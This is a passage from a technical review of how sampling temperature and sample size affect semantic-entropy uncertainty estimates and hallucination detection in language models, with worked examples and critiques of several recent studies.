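The results probably disagree because the models are more certain of each token in function calls than in factual answers. Ye and colleagues measured an average token probability of 0.97 for function calls and 0.71 for Natural Questions. The function-call samples formed 3.4 clusters on average, compared with 6.4 for Natural Questions. Models writing function calls at T = 1 therefore tend to repeat themselves, often including their mistakes, so more randomness helps. In one example, all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's samples included the same argument that did not belong. On factual questions, answers at T = 1 already vary so much that many right answers look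 uncertain too, so less randomness helps. Neither group tested this explanation directly. Both tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Ministral-8B, but Ye and colleagues report the effect of temperature only as an average over all eight models, so we can't tell whether the effect reversed between tasks for either of these two.

Temperature also affected which method scored higher. On the combined tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.74 at T = 1 and 0.78 at T = 1.5, while the negative log-probability of the single greedy call, which takes much less compute, scored 0.76. Ye and colleagues still conclude that sampling has no clear advantage, because it takes ten times as much compute and scored lower on the test sets that included requests none of the available functions could satisfy. That seems fair, especially since picking T = 1.5 after seeing the test results favors semantic entropy. But a comparison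 at only one temperature could have favored either method, depending on the temperature chosen.

### Fitting a temperature

If the best temperature depends on the task, it can be fitted to the task. Lamb and colleagues do this with token-level temperature scaling, which learns a single temperature from a separate set of questions with known answers. They describe two training objectives. The first favours the temperature that makes the tokens of the reference answer most probable. The second does the same where the model's top token is correct, but where that token is wrong, it favours spreading probability over the whole vocabulary. Neither objective includes semantic entropy or AUROC, so the gains in the table are a side effect of better token probabilities.

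More flexible methods did worse. Adaptive temperature scaling, which trains a small extra network to choose a temperature for each token, scored 0.575 on SQuAD, below even the unadjusted model. Lamb and colleagues argue that such a flexible method ends up adjusting to filler words, which are frequent but carry little meaning, whereas a single temperature for the whole answer can't be adjusted for those words separately.

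A fitted temperature does not always detect wrong answers better than a fixed one. The results above use discrete semantic entropy. When the clusters are weighted by the model's probabilities instead, T = 0.5 scores 0.745 on Natural Questions and the fitted temperature scores 0.737.

The choice of which answer to grade mattered about as much as the temperature. Lamb and colleagues also tried grading up to four answers from the largest cluster instead of the greedy answer, counting the model as correct if any of them was correct. On SQuAD, this raised the AUROC at the fitted temperature from 0.707 to 0.780 but lowered it at T = 1 from 0.590 to 0.569. The apparent benefit of fitting the temperature nearly doubled, from 0.12 to 0.21. However, the temperature here changes which answers count as wrong as well as their scores, so the 0.21 figure combines both effects.

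### Mixing temperatures

Cecere and colleagues wanted to avoid fitting altogether, since it needs labelled questions for every new model and task. Their method spreads the answers to each prompt over a range of temperatures:

1. Choose a lowest and a highest temperature, here 0.1 and 1.
2. Divide the range into as many evenly spaced values as there are answers. Five answers give 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.
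3. Draw temperatures from this list without replacement, and generate one answer at each.
4. Compute the uncertainty score as usual.

Despite the name "Monte Carlo", step 3 always selects the same temperatures in their experiments. It draws five without replacement from a set of five, so every prompt gets one answer at each temperature.

Averaged over 68 combinations of model, question set and scoring method, mixing temperatures gave an AUROC 3.77% lower than the fixed temperature that scored best on the test questions themselves. The shortfall was 5.34% for the fixed temperature that had done best on average for other models and question sets, and 5.85% for a fixed temperature picked at random. These percentages are relative, so if the best temperature's AUROC were 0.75, the three strategies would score about 0.72, 0.71 and 0.71. Mixing beat the temperature chosen from other models and question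 sets in 63% of cases and the random one in 72%.

The average combines scoring methods that gave opposite results. Four of the five scores measure how much the answers vary, and for those, mixing fell 2.6% short, compared with 5.7% for a random temperature. The fifth is P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. For P(True), a random temperature did better, falling 6.5% short, compared with 9.2% for mixing.

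Cecere and colleagues go further, saying that their method "achieves statistical parity" with the benchmark for every score, model and question set because the differences were not significant at the 95% level. But a non-significant result doesn't establish parity, since the data may be just as compatible with a difference large enough to matter as with no difference. If half of 1,000 graded answers are wrong, the standard 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.75 runs from about 0.72 to 0.78. Two methods whose true AUROCs differed by 0.03, roughly the average shortfall here, would usually have overlapping intervals.

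To show parity, the researchers would have to choose the smallest difference that matters, say 0.02, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.02 and 0.02. They could narrow that interval by resampling the same questions for both methods, which removes the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. Several of their results make parity doubtful. With semantic entropy and Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the benchmark scored 0.82 and mixed temperatures scored 0.75. With P(True) and Falcon-7B-Instruct on BioASQ, the benchmark scored 0.62 and mixed temperatures scored 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

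Choosing the best of several temperatures on the test questions also introduces an error in the other direction. The chosen temperature may score highest partly by luck, so the benchmark's AUROC is somewhat too high, and a strategy exactly as good as the best fixed temperature would still tend to score below it. The real shortfall is therefore probably smaller than 3.77%, but measuring how much smaller would require new questions.

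Mixing temperatures looks like a sensible default for someone without labelled questions who mainly wants to rank answers by how much samples disagree. It improves AUROC only slightly over an arbitrary temperature, by about 0.015 on average, but takes no extra compute. However, the score no longer estimates the entropy at any stated temperature. In the running example, averaging each meaning's probability over the five temperatures gives an entropy of 0.67 nats, close to the value at T = 0.6 and far from the 1.15 nats at T = 1.

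### How much extra answers help

Drawing more samples per prompt improves detection by making each score less noisy. Suppose every wrong answer comes from a prompt like the running example, with an entropy of 1.15 nats, and every right answer comes from a prompt with two meanings at probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 (0.33 nats). The AUROC would be 1 with unlimited samples. It is 0.87 with five samples per prompt, because the scores overlap and often tie, and 0.97 with ten, so most of the possible gain comes from the first ten samples. Gains are smaller in real data because some wrong answers come from prompts with low entropy, and no number of samples will separate those from the right ones.

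The function-calling experiments fit this pattern. Ye and colleagues found that, at a temperature of 1, sampling five answers instead of ten lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05. Sampling 30 instead of ten raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03, and sampling 40 raised it no further.

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, found a similar curve for models that answer questions about pictures. On A-OKVQA, a set of picture questions that need general knowledge, detection improved most as the number of answers rose from five to about 15 to 20, then levelled off. Temperatures of 0.8 to 1 worked best for both models they tried. Unlike ordinary semantic entropy, their method adds slight random noise to the picture before each answer and takes account of how far apart the clusters are in meaning. Extra answers may therefore stop helping at a different point in plain repeated sampling, where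 the picture stays the same.

Adding noise to the picture improved detection more than a few extra answers would. When Ta and colleagues combined this noise with ordinary semantic entropy, still with ten answers at T = 1, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL rose from 0.70 to 0.76. They argue that a model which has firmly misread a picture repeats its mistake however often it is sampled, and that disturbing the picture can lead it to answer differently.

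Lamb and colleagues found that sample size had less effect. They drew between five and 25 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, and the AUROC stayed roughly level. This result covers one model and one question set. It also concerns confidence scores such as the agreement rate rather than entropy, which may explain part of the difference from the function-calling study. Another possible reason is that function-call samples agree so often that many prompts tie at zero entropy, and a few more answers can break the ties.

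Calibration did improve with more answers in the same experiment. Lamb and colleagues measured it by grouping the answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap shrank as the number of answers grew, but only slightly beyond about ten.

For example, suppose a model splits evenly between two meanings, so neither should get a confidence above 0.5. Chance will usually put one meaning ahead, so the agreement rate averages 0.69 with five answers, 0.62 with ten and 0.58 with 25. If the leading meaning is right half the time, the agreement rate overstates confidence by 0.19, 0.12 and 0.08. But even 0.69 is well below the 1.0 of a prompt whose answers all agree, so ranking the two prompts by agreement would usually still put them in the right order.

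### Scores from a single output

*Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) compared ways of generating text in question answering, summarisation, translation and programming. It did not measure disagreement among samples, although it seems at first to show that sampling settings hardly matter. Each model wrote one output per prompt, and the uncertainty score came from its token probabilities, either as the negative log-probability of the whole text or as the average entropy per token. The paper judged these scores by the prediction–rejection ratio, which compares discarding the most uncertain outputs first with discarding the worst ones first. A ratio of 100 would mean that both methods performed equally well.

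Most of the decoding methods tested always give the same output for the same prompt. Contrastive search, which penalises tokens that resemble earlier ones to reduce repetition, did best on average for models trained on human preferences. Its lead over greedy decoding was slight. With the log-probability score, it achieved 24.0 against 23.6 for a version of Llama-3-8B and 31.4 against 30.5 for Zephyr-7B.

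Methods that alter the probabilities more heavily could lower the ratio sharply. Contrastive decoding subtracts the log-probabilities of a small, weak model from those of the main one. It cut the ratio from 63 to 16 for Llama-2-7B-Chat on TriviaQA, although on translation the same model did better with it than with greedy decoding. Beam search cut the ratio from 82 to 48 for Llama-3-8B on one measure of translation quality, but did less harm before preference training. Since the decoding method changes both the output and its score, these figures reflect how well the two still match.

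In a smaller test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Hashimoto and colleagues also tried random sampling, with temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2 or top-p at 0.9. The average ratio was 31.2 for greedy decoding, 30.8 for temperature sampling and 31.0 for top-p. This is good evidence that a little randomness does not spoil a score based on one output's probabilities, but it is not evidence about scores based on disagreement.

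### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when the scores change in a way that matters to a system with a fixed threshold. In the earlier example, three wrong answers score 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 nats and two right ones score 0.5 and 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. If a different setting halved every score, the AUROC would not change, but a system that abstains above 1 nat would catch none of the wrong answers instead of one.

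Small samples have a similar but less uniform effect, because the bias varies between prompts. Prompts with many plausible meanings tend to have high entropy and a large bias, so a smaller sample often compresses the range of entropy estimates without changing the ranking of prompts very much. An experiment that reports only AUROC will then show little effect of sample size, even when the entropy estimates are far too low.

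Temperature, by contrast, can reorder prompts even with unlimited samples. A shift common to all prompts couldn't have changed Qwen's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.755 to 0.833. Rescaling the finished scores and rescaling the token logits are both called temperature scaling, but as Ye and colleagues point out, only the first is certain to preserve the order of the prompts.

The order of the answers can change even when the AUROC does not. AUROC counts only comparisons between a wrong answer and a right one, and gains in some comparisons can cancel losses in others. Suppose the three wrong answers above scored 1.2, 0.4 and 0.6 instead. The wrong answer would still rank above the right one in five of the six comparisons, so the AUROC would stay at 0.83, but a different wrong answer would now rank below the right one. Two settings with equal AUROCs can therefore send different answers to a human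 reviewer.

Pooling tasks can reveal a shift in scores that doesn't affect the AUROC of each task. If a setting raises every score on one task by 0.3 nats and leaves another task's scores alone, neither task's AUROC changes, but the combined ranking changes. Ye and colleagues tested combinations of tasks because a mixture can have a lower AUROC than any of its parts, and a deployed system will usually apply one threshold to everything it receives.

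They also found that the method with the higher AUROC can be the worse choice for a particular use. On their combined tasks, the greedy call's log-probability had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy, 0.76 against 0.74. But over the range where a system rejects up to 30% of its calls, semantic entropy achieved 43% of the possible reduction in errors, against 40% for log-probability. AUROC covers the whole range of scores, including those where no system would set its threshold.

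Calibration can mislead in the opposite way. A model that is right half the time and reports a confidence of 0.5 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Lamb and colleagues found something similar on SQuAD, where the unadjusted models were already well calibrated but Qwen's AUROC was only 0.59. In *UMPIRE*, a method for models that handle pictures, sound and video, Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) require an uncertainty score to rank wrong answers above right ones. They separately require the chance of error to rise linearly with the score, so that users can predict the effect of moving a threshold.

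### Little sensitivity or a great deal?

Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from what the researchers varied and how they judged the result.

| Study | What varied | Effect | Models and release years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and colleagues | 5 to 25 answers | AUROC roughly level, calibration better | Llama-3.1-8B (2024) |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Greedy or random decoding of one output | Almost none | Llama-2-7B (2023) |
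| Ye and colleagues | 10 to 30 answers | AUROC up 0.01 to 0.03 | Eight models, 0.5 to 12 billion parameters (2024–2025) |
| Ta and colleagues | 5 to 20 answers | Clear gain, then level | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-4B (2025) |
| Cecere and colleagues | Temperature, 0.1 to 1 | A random choice costs 5.85% | Falcon, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B (2023–2024) |
| Ye and colleagues | T = 0.5 instead of 1 | AUROC down 0.01 to 0.09 | Same eight models |
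| Lamb and colleagues | T = 0.5 instead of 1 | AUROC up 0.06 to 0.08 | Qwen2.5-7B (2024) |

The studies that found little effect either added answers to a sample already large enough to rank prompts fairly well or scored a single output. The larger effects came mostly from changing the temperature used to draw repeated samples. The *Nature* paper's remark that semantic entropy is not "particularly sensitive" to the sampling scheme may well hold for the settings it was meant to cover, but it cannot safely be extended to every temperature between 0.5 and 1.5.

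All these models have downloadable weights or close equivalents, and the largest, Falcon-40B, dates from 2023. None of the AUROC experiments used a leading commercial model from 2026 or one that reasons at length before it answers. It is only a guess, but newer models may well assign higher probability to each token they choose on easy factual questions, as the older ones already do on function calls, which would make the best temperature higher than Lamb and colleagues found. This would be hard to test on many commercial models because the provider fixes the temperature, though users can still choose the number of answers.

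## What does agreement or disagreement among samples show?

When all N answers to a prompt have the same meaning, the plug-in estimate is exactly zero. That looks like complete certainty, but a small sample can't establish it. Suppose the model gives all other meanings a total probability of q. The chance that N answers avoid them is $(1-q)^N$, which falls below 5% once q is larger than

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

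This is a 95% upper bound on the combined probability of the meanings that did not appear.

| Unanimous answers | Upper bound on other meanings | Entropy at the bound, one other meaning (nats) | Entropy at the bound, ten equally likely others (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.69 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.57 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Ten identical answers are therefore compatible with an entropy above 1 nat, the threshold at which the system in earlier examples abstains. It takes 59 unanimous answers to push the bound below 5%, and 299 to push it below 1%. The Good–Turing and Chao–Shen estimates don't help, because both are also zero for a unanimous sample.

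The bound is exact if the researcher chooses the meaning before sampling, for instance the meaning of the greedy answer. If the researcher instead uses whichever meaning the samples all share, the guaranteed confidence level at N = 5 drops to about 93%.

The bound also considers each prompt separately, so it is pessimistic for a whole test set. If half the prompts had only one possible meaning and half were like the running example, only 7% of the unanimous five-answer samples would come from the uncertain half. A researcher who knows roughly how common uncertain prompts are can trust unanimity more than the bound alone would justify, but someone with a single prompt cannot.

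### Models that repeat themselves

Some models give the same answer repeatedly. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often this happens on 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. When Qwen3-14B answered each question ten times at T = 1, all ten answers fell into one cluster for 40% of the questions, a share called the single-cluster rate.

Liu's main clustering method compares spelling rather than meaning. It divides the number of two-character sequences that two answers share by the number that appear in either answer, and puts the answers in the same cluster if the result is at least 0.4. A second method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. A third is the two-way entailment test normally used to compute semantic entropy.

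| What Liu varied | Questions | Single-cluster rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 7 or 10 answers | 790 | 46%, 42%, 40%, 40% |
| T = 0.3, 0.7, 1 or 1.5, with five answers | 50 | 62%, 46%, 42%, 38% |
| No truncation or top-p = 0.9 | 200 | 28.5%, 33.5% |
| Answers cut off at 40, 100 or 200 tokens | 50 | 32%, 10%, 8% |
| Clustering by spelling or by embeddings | 790 | 40%, 79% |
| Clustering by spelling or by entailment | 200 | 28.5%, 6–9% |

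If the answers agreed only by luck, the rate of agreement would fall quickly as N rose. In the running example, the chance of agreement falls from 23% with three answers to 0.6% with ten. Liu's rate fell only from 46% to 40%, which suggests that most of these questions had one strongly dominant answer. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because Liu's method merges two clusters if any answer in one resembles any answer in the other. An extra answer can therefore link clusters that were separate before, which makes the rate fall less than it otherwise would.

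The temperature results come from only 50 questions, so the difference between T = 1 and T = 1.5 is two questions. In a separate test, Liu tried only top-p truncation and a lower temperature, both of which normally increase agreement, yet concludes that no decoding strategy brings the rate below its baseline.

### How far the rate depends on the clustering

The choice of clustering method moved the rate by 39 percentage points on the full question set, against 6 for the number of answers and 24 for temperature. The threshold matters too. On 200 questions, tightening the embedding threshold from 0.70 to 0.95 cut the rate from 95.5% to 18%. (The main text has the rate rising as the threshold gets stricter, which is impossible, since a stricter threshold can only split clusters.)

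The standard entailment method found a single cluster for only 6% to 9% of the questions. Liu argues that entailment is too strict here and separates paraphrases, which does happen. But the same gap would appear if the embeddings were merging answers that really differ. Liu ran two unrelated embedding models on the same 50 questions and found single-cluster rates of 78% and 92%, but the correlation between their cluster counts was only 0.03. Liu treats these results as independent confirmation. However, if both models were detecting the same repetition, they should tend to find it in the same questions, so the low correlation makes false merging a serious possibility.

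Comparisons between model families have the same weakness. With spelling-based clusters, the rate on 200 questions was 28.5% for Qwen3-14B, 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 1% for Mistral-7B. Yet Mistral-7B is the model that scored 78% and 92% with embeddings. In a test of numerical precision on 30 questions, it also reached 63% with spelling-based clusters, at a stricter threshold than the one that gave 1%, and those two figures are hard to reconcile. It is safest to conclude only that some models repeat themselves on many TruthfulQA questions. It remains unclear how many questions are affected and which models repeat themselves most. One researcher did the study, using compressed models of up to 14 billion parameters and no commercial systems.

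### What a high single-cluster rate does to detection

Semantic entropy necessarily had an AUROC of 0.5 on the single-cluster questions, because every score was zero, so every comparison was a tie.

The score can still be useful on the whole question set. Suppose 40% of prompts produce unanimous answers and 20% of those answers are wrong, compared with 60% of the answers to the other prompts. A score that recorded only whether the answers agreed would have an AUROC of 0.69. Liu's rule of thumb, that sampling-based estimates are unreliable once the single-cluster rate passes 5%, is therefore too strict, because reliability depends on how often the unanimous answers are right.

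Repetition also explains only part of the poor detection in Liu's experiment. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 on all 790 questions and only 0.57 on those whose answers formed several clusters. Noisy grading may explain some of the poor detection. A 3-billion-parameter model graded the answers, and its grades matched labels based on TruthfulQA's reference answers 77% of the time.

### Does later training reduce variety?

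Liu attributes the repetition to post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. The single-cluster rate was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the instruction-tuned version. Ten answers formed an average of 9.3 clusters with the base version and 3.6 with the instruction-tuned version.

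Liu's evidence for blaming DPO in particular is weak. In one family of models, the rate rose from 0% to 1.5% with supervised fine-tuning and then to 4.0% with DPO, a difference of five questions out of 200 between the two stages. The average number of clusters fell by about 0.6 at each stage. In a second family, it rose slightly after DPO and a further stage of reinforcement learning.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) also found that post-training reduces variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, they tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks. They drew 16 outputs per prompt at T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.95, and measured how far apart the outputs' embeddings were. The two fully trained versions kept only 34% and 38% of the base model's variety.

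How much variety each training stage removed depended on the training data. The reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning, which used text from two teacher models, and another 4% in DPO. The ordinary assistant, trained on text from more sources, lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and another 23% in DPO. For story writing, by contrast, *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that DPO reduced variety much more than supervised fine-tuning did. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that larger instruction-tuned models mostly wrote less varied stories than smaller ones.

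Turning off the Olmo model's reasoning text at inference made the model less accurate but did not restore the variety of its final answers. On creative writing, the reasoning version's vocabulary became more varied while its stories became more alike, so a method that groups samples by their exact wording could miss much of the repetition.

Samples can become less varied because a model has improved. If it stops giving wrong answers, its samples will agree more often and its entropy should fall. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct outputs. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss in variety remained when they compared only correct outputs. On a Python programming test the figure was 38%, so most of the loss there came from removing errors. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites a study of code generation by Shypula and colleagues in which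 preference-tuned models produced more varied valid programs than base models, mainly because more of their programs were valid.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Sampling is worst at detecting errors when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is common. It tested Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B on English and Chinese trivia. When all the sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, they were wrong 14% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the question set.

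Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples at T = 0.5 all agreed with it. They then compared how well several methods distinguished right answers from these errors and from errors that varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two question sets.

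| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a second model's internal states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

As in Liu's study, the figures for semantic entropy are low largely because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. Correct answers sometimes vary, so they can look more uncertain than these errors, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5. The other rows are more informative because they show that these errors are also harder to find with methods that don't measure disagreement.

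Tan and colleagues counted errors in Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. As model size increased, errors that varied across samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer, held steady or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of the total.

Some of these errors may look self-consistent only because of the sampling temperature, which the researchers did not vary. In the running example, all 15 answers would mean A about 11% of the time at T = 0.5, but only 0.05% of the time at T = 1. Samples that agree on an error at T = 0.5 might therefore give differing answers at a higher temperature. How many of the errors this applies to is unknown.

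### What token probabilities can add

Token probabilities can distinguish between some prompts whose sampled answers all agree. Ten sampled answers will all agree about 90% of the time if the model gives one meaning a probability of 0.99, and about 11% of the time if it gives that meaning only 0.80. The uncertainty estimate is zero for either unanimous sample, but for one-word answers the token probabilities show the difference. They are harder to interpret for longer answers, because the same meaning can be worded in many ways.

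On the single-cluster questions, Liu averaged the entropy of the next-token distribution over one greedy answer and got an AUROC of 0.60, slightly better than guessing. The same kind of score reached 0.72 on grade-school mathematics problems, but answer length alone reached 0.85 there, and adding entropy to length barely improved the result.

Ma and colleagues use the logits directly. The softmax function discards their overall level, since adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. Their score, semantic energy, keeps that level by averaging the negative logits of the chosen tokens. On questions where all the samples fell into one cluster, its AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.67. They caution that logits behave like energies only because of indirect constraints in training, so the score may not work equally well for every model.

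In the model family where Liu measured both, average token entropy fell by 34% from the base model to the DPO version, while average semantic entropy fell by only 13%. These measurements don't support Liu's explanation for such results, which is that preference training destroys variety between answers but leaves most token-level uncertainty intact. Part of the gap may be a ceiling effect, since the base model's semantic entropy was already close to the maximum for ten answers.

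Scores computed from logits can rank single-cluster prompts differently, although Liu also argues that they must all rank them identically. Suppose a model picks a token with probability 0.6. If one other token holds the remaining 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 nats. If 40 tokens share the 0.4 equally, the entropy is 2.15 nats, although the chosen token's probability is the same. The scores can therefore disagree, so comparing several of them on the model in question is worthwhile.

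### Different answers that are all acceptable

Samples can also disagree when none of them is wrong. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, give the example "What is a date?" A model might correctly describe a fruit, a day in the calendar or a romantic meeting. If it gives each answer a third of the time, its semantic entropy is 1.10 nats, and a system that abstains above 1 nat would not answer.

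They propose measuring the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer. A judge, usually another language model, marks each of the N samples as acceptable or not, and the score is the share that passes. In the running example, the score would be 0.91 if A, B and C were all acceptable and 0.05 if only D were, while the entropy is 1.15 nats in both cases. If the judge is accurate, the score avoids the small-sample bias that affects entropy, but it is still noisy with ten answers.

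Ilia and Aziz tested the score with OPT models of 2.7 to 30 billion parameters on questions about a passage, ambiguous factual questions (AmbigQA) and next-word prediction. With ten samples at T = 1, the score generally detected errors better than semantic entropy. The clearest exception was OPT-13B on AmbigQA. On 50 passage questions that the researchers labelled by hand, the automatic version of their score beat even a version of semantic entropy in which humans did the clustering.

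Two features of the comparison favoured the new score. The researchers divided semantic entropy by its maximum for the number of clusters found, so an even split between two meanings counted as being as uncertain as ten different answers. The judges were also Mistral models from 2024, while the OPT models date from 2022. A stronger judge may be able to answer the question without the samples, in which case much of the gain comes from the judge's knowledge rather than from better use of the samples. The judge used for passage questions matched human labels about 76% of the time.

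Newer models have the same problem with ambiguity. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) sampled ten answers at T = 1 from models including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. High uncertainty was associated with a high error rate on clear questions, but only weakly on ambiguous ones. For example, the question of how many levels Pac-Man has can be answered with 256, the total, or 21, the level where the difficulty stops rising. An error predictor based on semantic entropy estimated a 74% chance that the model's answer to this question was wrong, although the answer was acceptable.

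Adding information about which questions were ambiguous improved the predictor. For Qwen3-14B with semantic entropy, human ambiguity labels raised the prediction–rejection ratio on AmbigQA from 0.42 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect. A classifier's ambiguity predictions raised it to 0.51. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded prediction carries more information than a yes-or-no label. But the classifier takes uncertainty scores as input, so its predictions may also contain information about errors that is unrelated to ambiguity. The gain from the human labels is therefore a better measure of how much ambiguity information helps.

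An ambiguous question distorts uncertainty estimates only if the model's answers reflect the ambiguity. *MAQA* (2024) reports that detection gets much worse on questions that ask for several answers than on the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, most of which seem to ask for one. The OPT models' answers to AmbigQA differed mostly in wording, which may explain why the new score had less of an advantage on that dataset.

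### Which failures more samples can cure

Four prompts illustrate the limits of sampling. In the first three, one other meaning holds the remaining probability.

| Model's answers at T = 1 | Chance that 10 agree | Chance that 100 agree |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer with probability 0.80 | 11% | Under one in a billion |
| Right answer with probability 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| Wrong answer with probability 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
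| Three acceptable answers, equally likely | 0.005% | Practically zero |

Sampling more answers will distinguish the first prompt from the second, which corrects false certainty caused by a small sample. If the false certainty comes from sampling at a low temperature, raising the temperature can correct it.

Neither can separate the second prompt from the third, because their distributions have the same shape. Raising the temperature to 2 lifts the minority meaning from 1% to 9% in both. For the fourth prompt, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the entropy, 1.10 nats, but the entropy would be the same if all three answers were wrong. In these cases the missing information has to come from another source, such as a reference document, a person or a different model. A second model is promising because models often fail on different questions. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent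 error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

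## Which safety conclusions change with the sampling settings?

A system that warns users or withholds answers needs a fixed threshold, so new sampling settings can change its behaviour even if the model stays the same. Suppose a developer flags any prompt with an estimated entropy above 0.4 nats. The running example has a true entropy of 1.15 nats at T = 1 and 0.51 at T = 0.5, so the system should flag it at either temperature. The table gives the chance that it does.

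| Answers per prompt | Estimate if one answer differs from the rest | Differing answers needed for a flag | Flagged at T = 1 | Flagged at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1 | 92% | 52% |
| 7 | 0.41 | 1 | 97% | 64% |
| 8 | 0.38 | 2 | 89% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 2 | 95% | 40% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 3 | Over 99% | 52% |

At T = 0.5, doubling the sample from five answers to ten makes the entropy estimate more accurate on average but lowers the warning rate from 52% to 40%. One differing answer in five puts the estimate above the threshold, but one in ten does not, so a sample of ten needs at least two differing answers to trigger a warning. The largest drop comes from adding the eighth answer, which more than halves the warning rate. With enough answers the system would flag this prompt almost every time, but with 20 the warning rate only returns to its level with five.

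The false alarm rate also depends on the number of sampled answers, N. A prompt with two meanings at probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats and should not trigger a warning, but the system flags it 41% of the time with five answers and 26% with ten. A developer who sees fewer warnings after increasing N therefore can't tell from the count alone whether the system is missing uncertain prompts more often or raising fewer false alarms.

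Setting the threshold as a share of the maximum entropy, ln N, doesn't solve the problem, because the maximum rises with N while the true entropy stays the same. A threshold of a quarter of the maximum is 0.58 nats for ten answers and 1.15 for 100. At T = 1, the system would flag the running example 91% of the time with ten answers but less than half the time with 100.

### A threshold borrowed from another study

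In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) tested fixed entropy thresholds on 706 medical images, each paired with a question. They drew 15 answers per question at T = 1 and rejected questions with an entropy above 0.3 or 0.6, roughly a quarter and half of the maximum. They used base-10 logarithms, so 0.3 is equivalent to 0.69 nats. The 0.3 threshold still accepts a question when the answers split nine to six between two meanings. Applying a threshold of 0.3 to entropy in nats would reject a question if only two of the 15 answers differed from the rest.

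The same threshold also had different effects on the two models Wienholt and colleagues tested. At 0.3, GPT-4o answered 334 questions with 76.3% accuracy, while GPT-4.1 answered 499 with 68.3% accuracy. When GPT-4o also answered 499 questions, at a threshold of 0.6, its accuracy was 65.9%, slightly below GPT-4.1's. (The paper prints 63.8% for GPT-4.1 and 62.9% for GPT-4o, but its results for the separate datasets and its stated gains give 68.3% and 65.9%.) Wienholt and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold on separate data for each model and clinical use.

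### Comparing two models

Even without a threshold, small samples can hide a difference between models. Suppose two models each give their most common answer to a prompt 80% of the time. Model X gives one alternative the other 20% of the time, while Model Y spreads that 20% evenly over 20 alternatives. The table shows their average plug-in estimates, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

| Answers per prompt | Model X (nats) | Model Y (nats) | Gap |
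|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.60 |

With ten answers per prompt, the measured gap is less than a third of the true gap, because a small sample misses most of Model Y's rare answers. Testing more prompts would not correct this. If some of those rare answers are dangerous, the comparison understates the difference in safety between the models, which matters most here.

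Two studies of the same model could report different uncertainty scores only because they used different sample sizes. In the running example, the average score is 0.76 nats with five answers and 0.93 nats with ten, a difference of 0.17 nats.

### A clinical test that changed little

Temperature made little difference in Testoni and Calixto's clinical study, which is also called *Mind the Gap* but is unrelated to the paper on story writing. They tested ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 medical specialties. To estimate semantic entropy, they sampled ten answers per question at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.9, then repeated the experiment at T = 1. The change had little effect on the models' accuracy ranking, the calibration of entropy, or how well entropy separated right answers from wrong ones.

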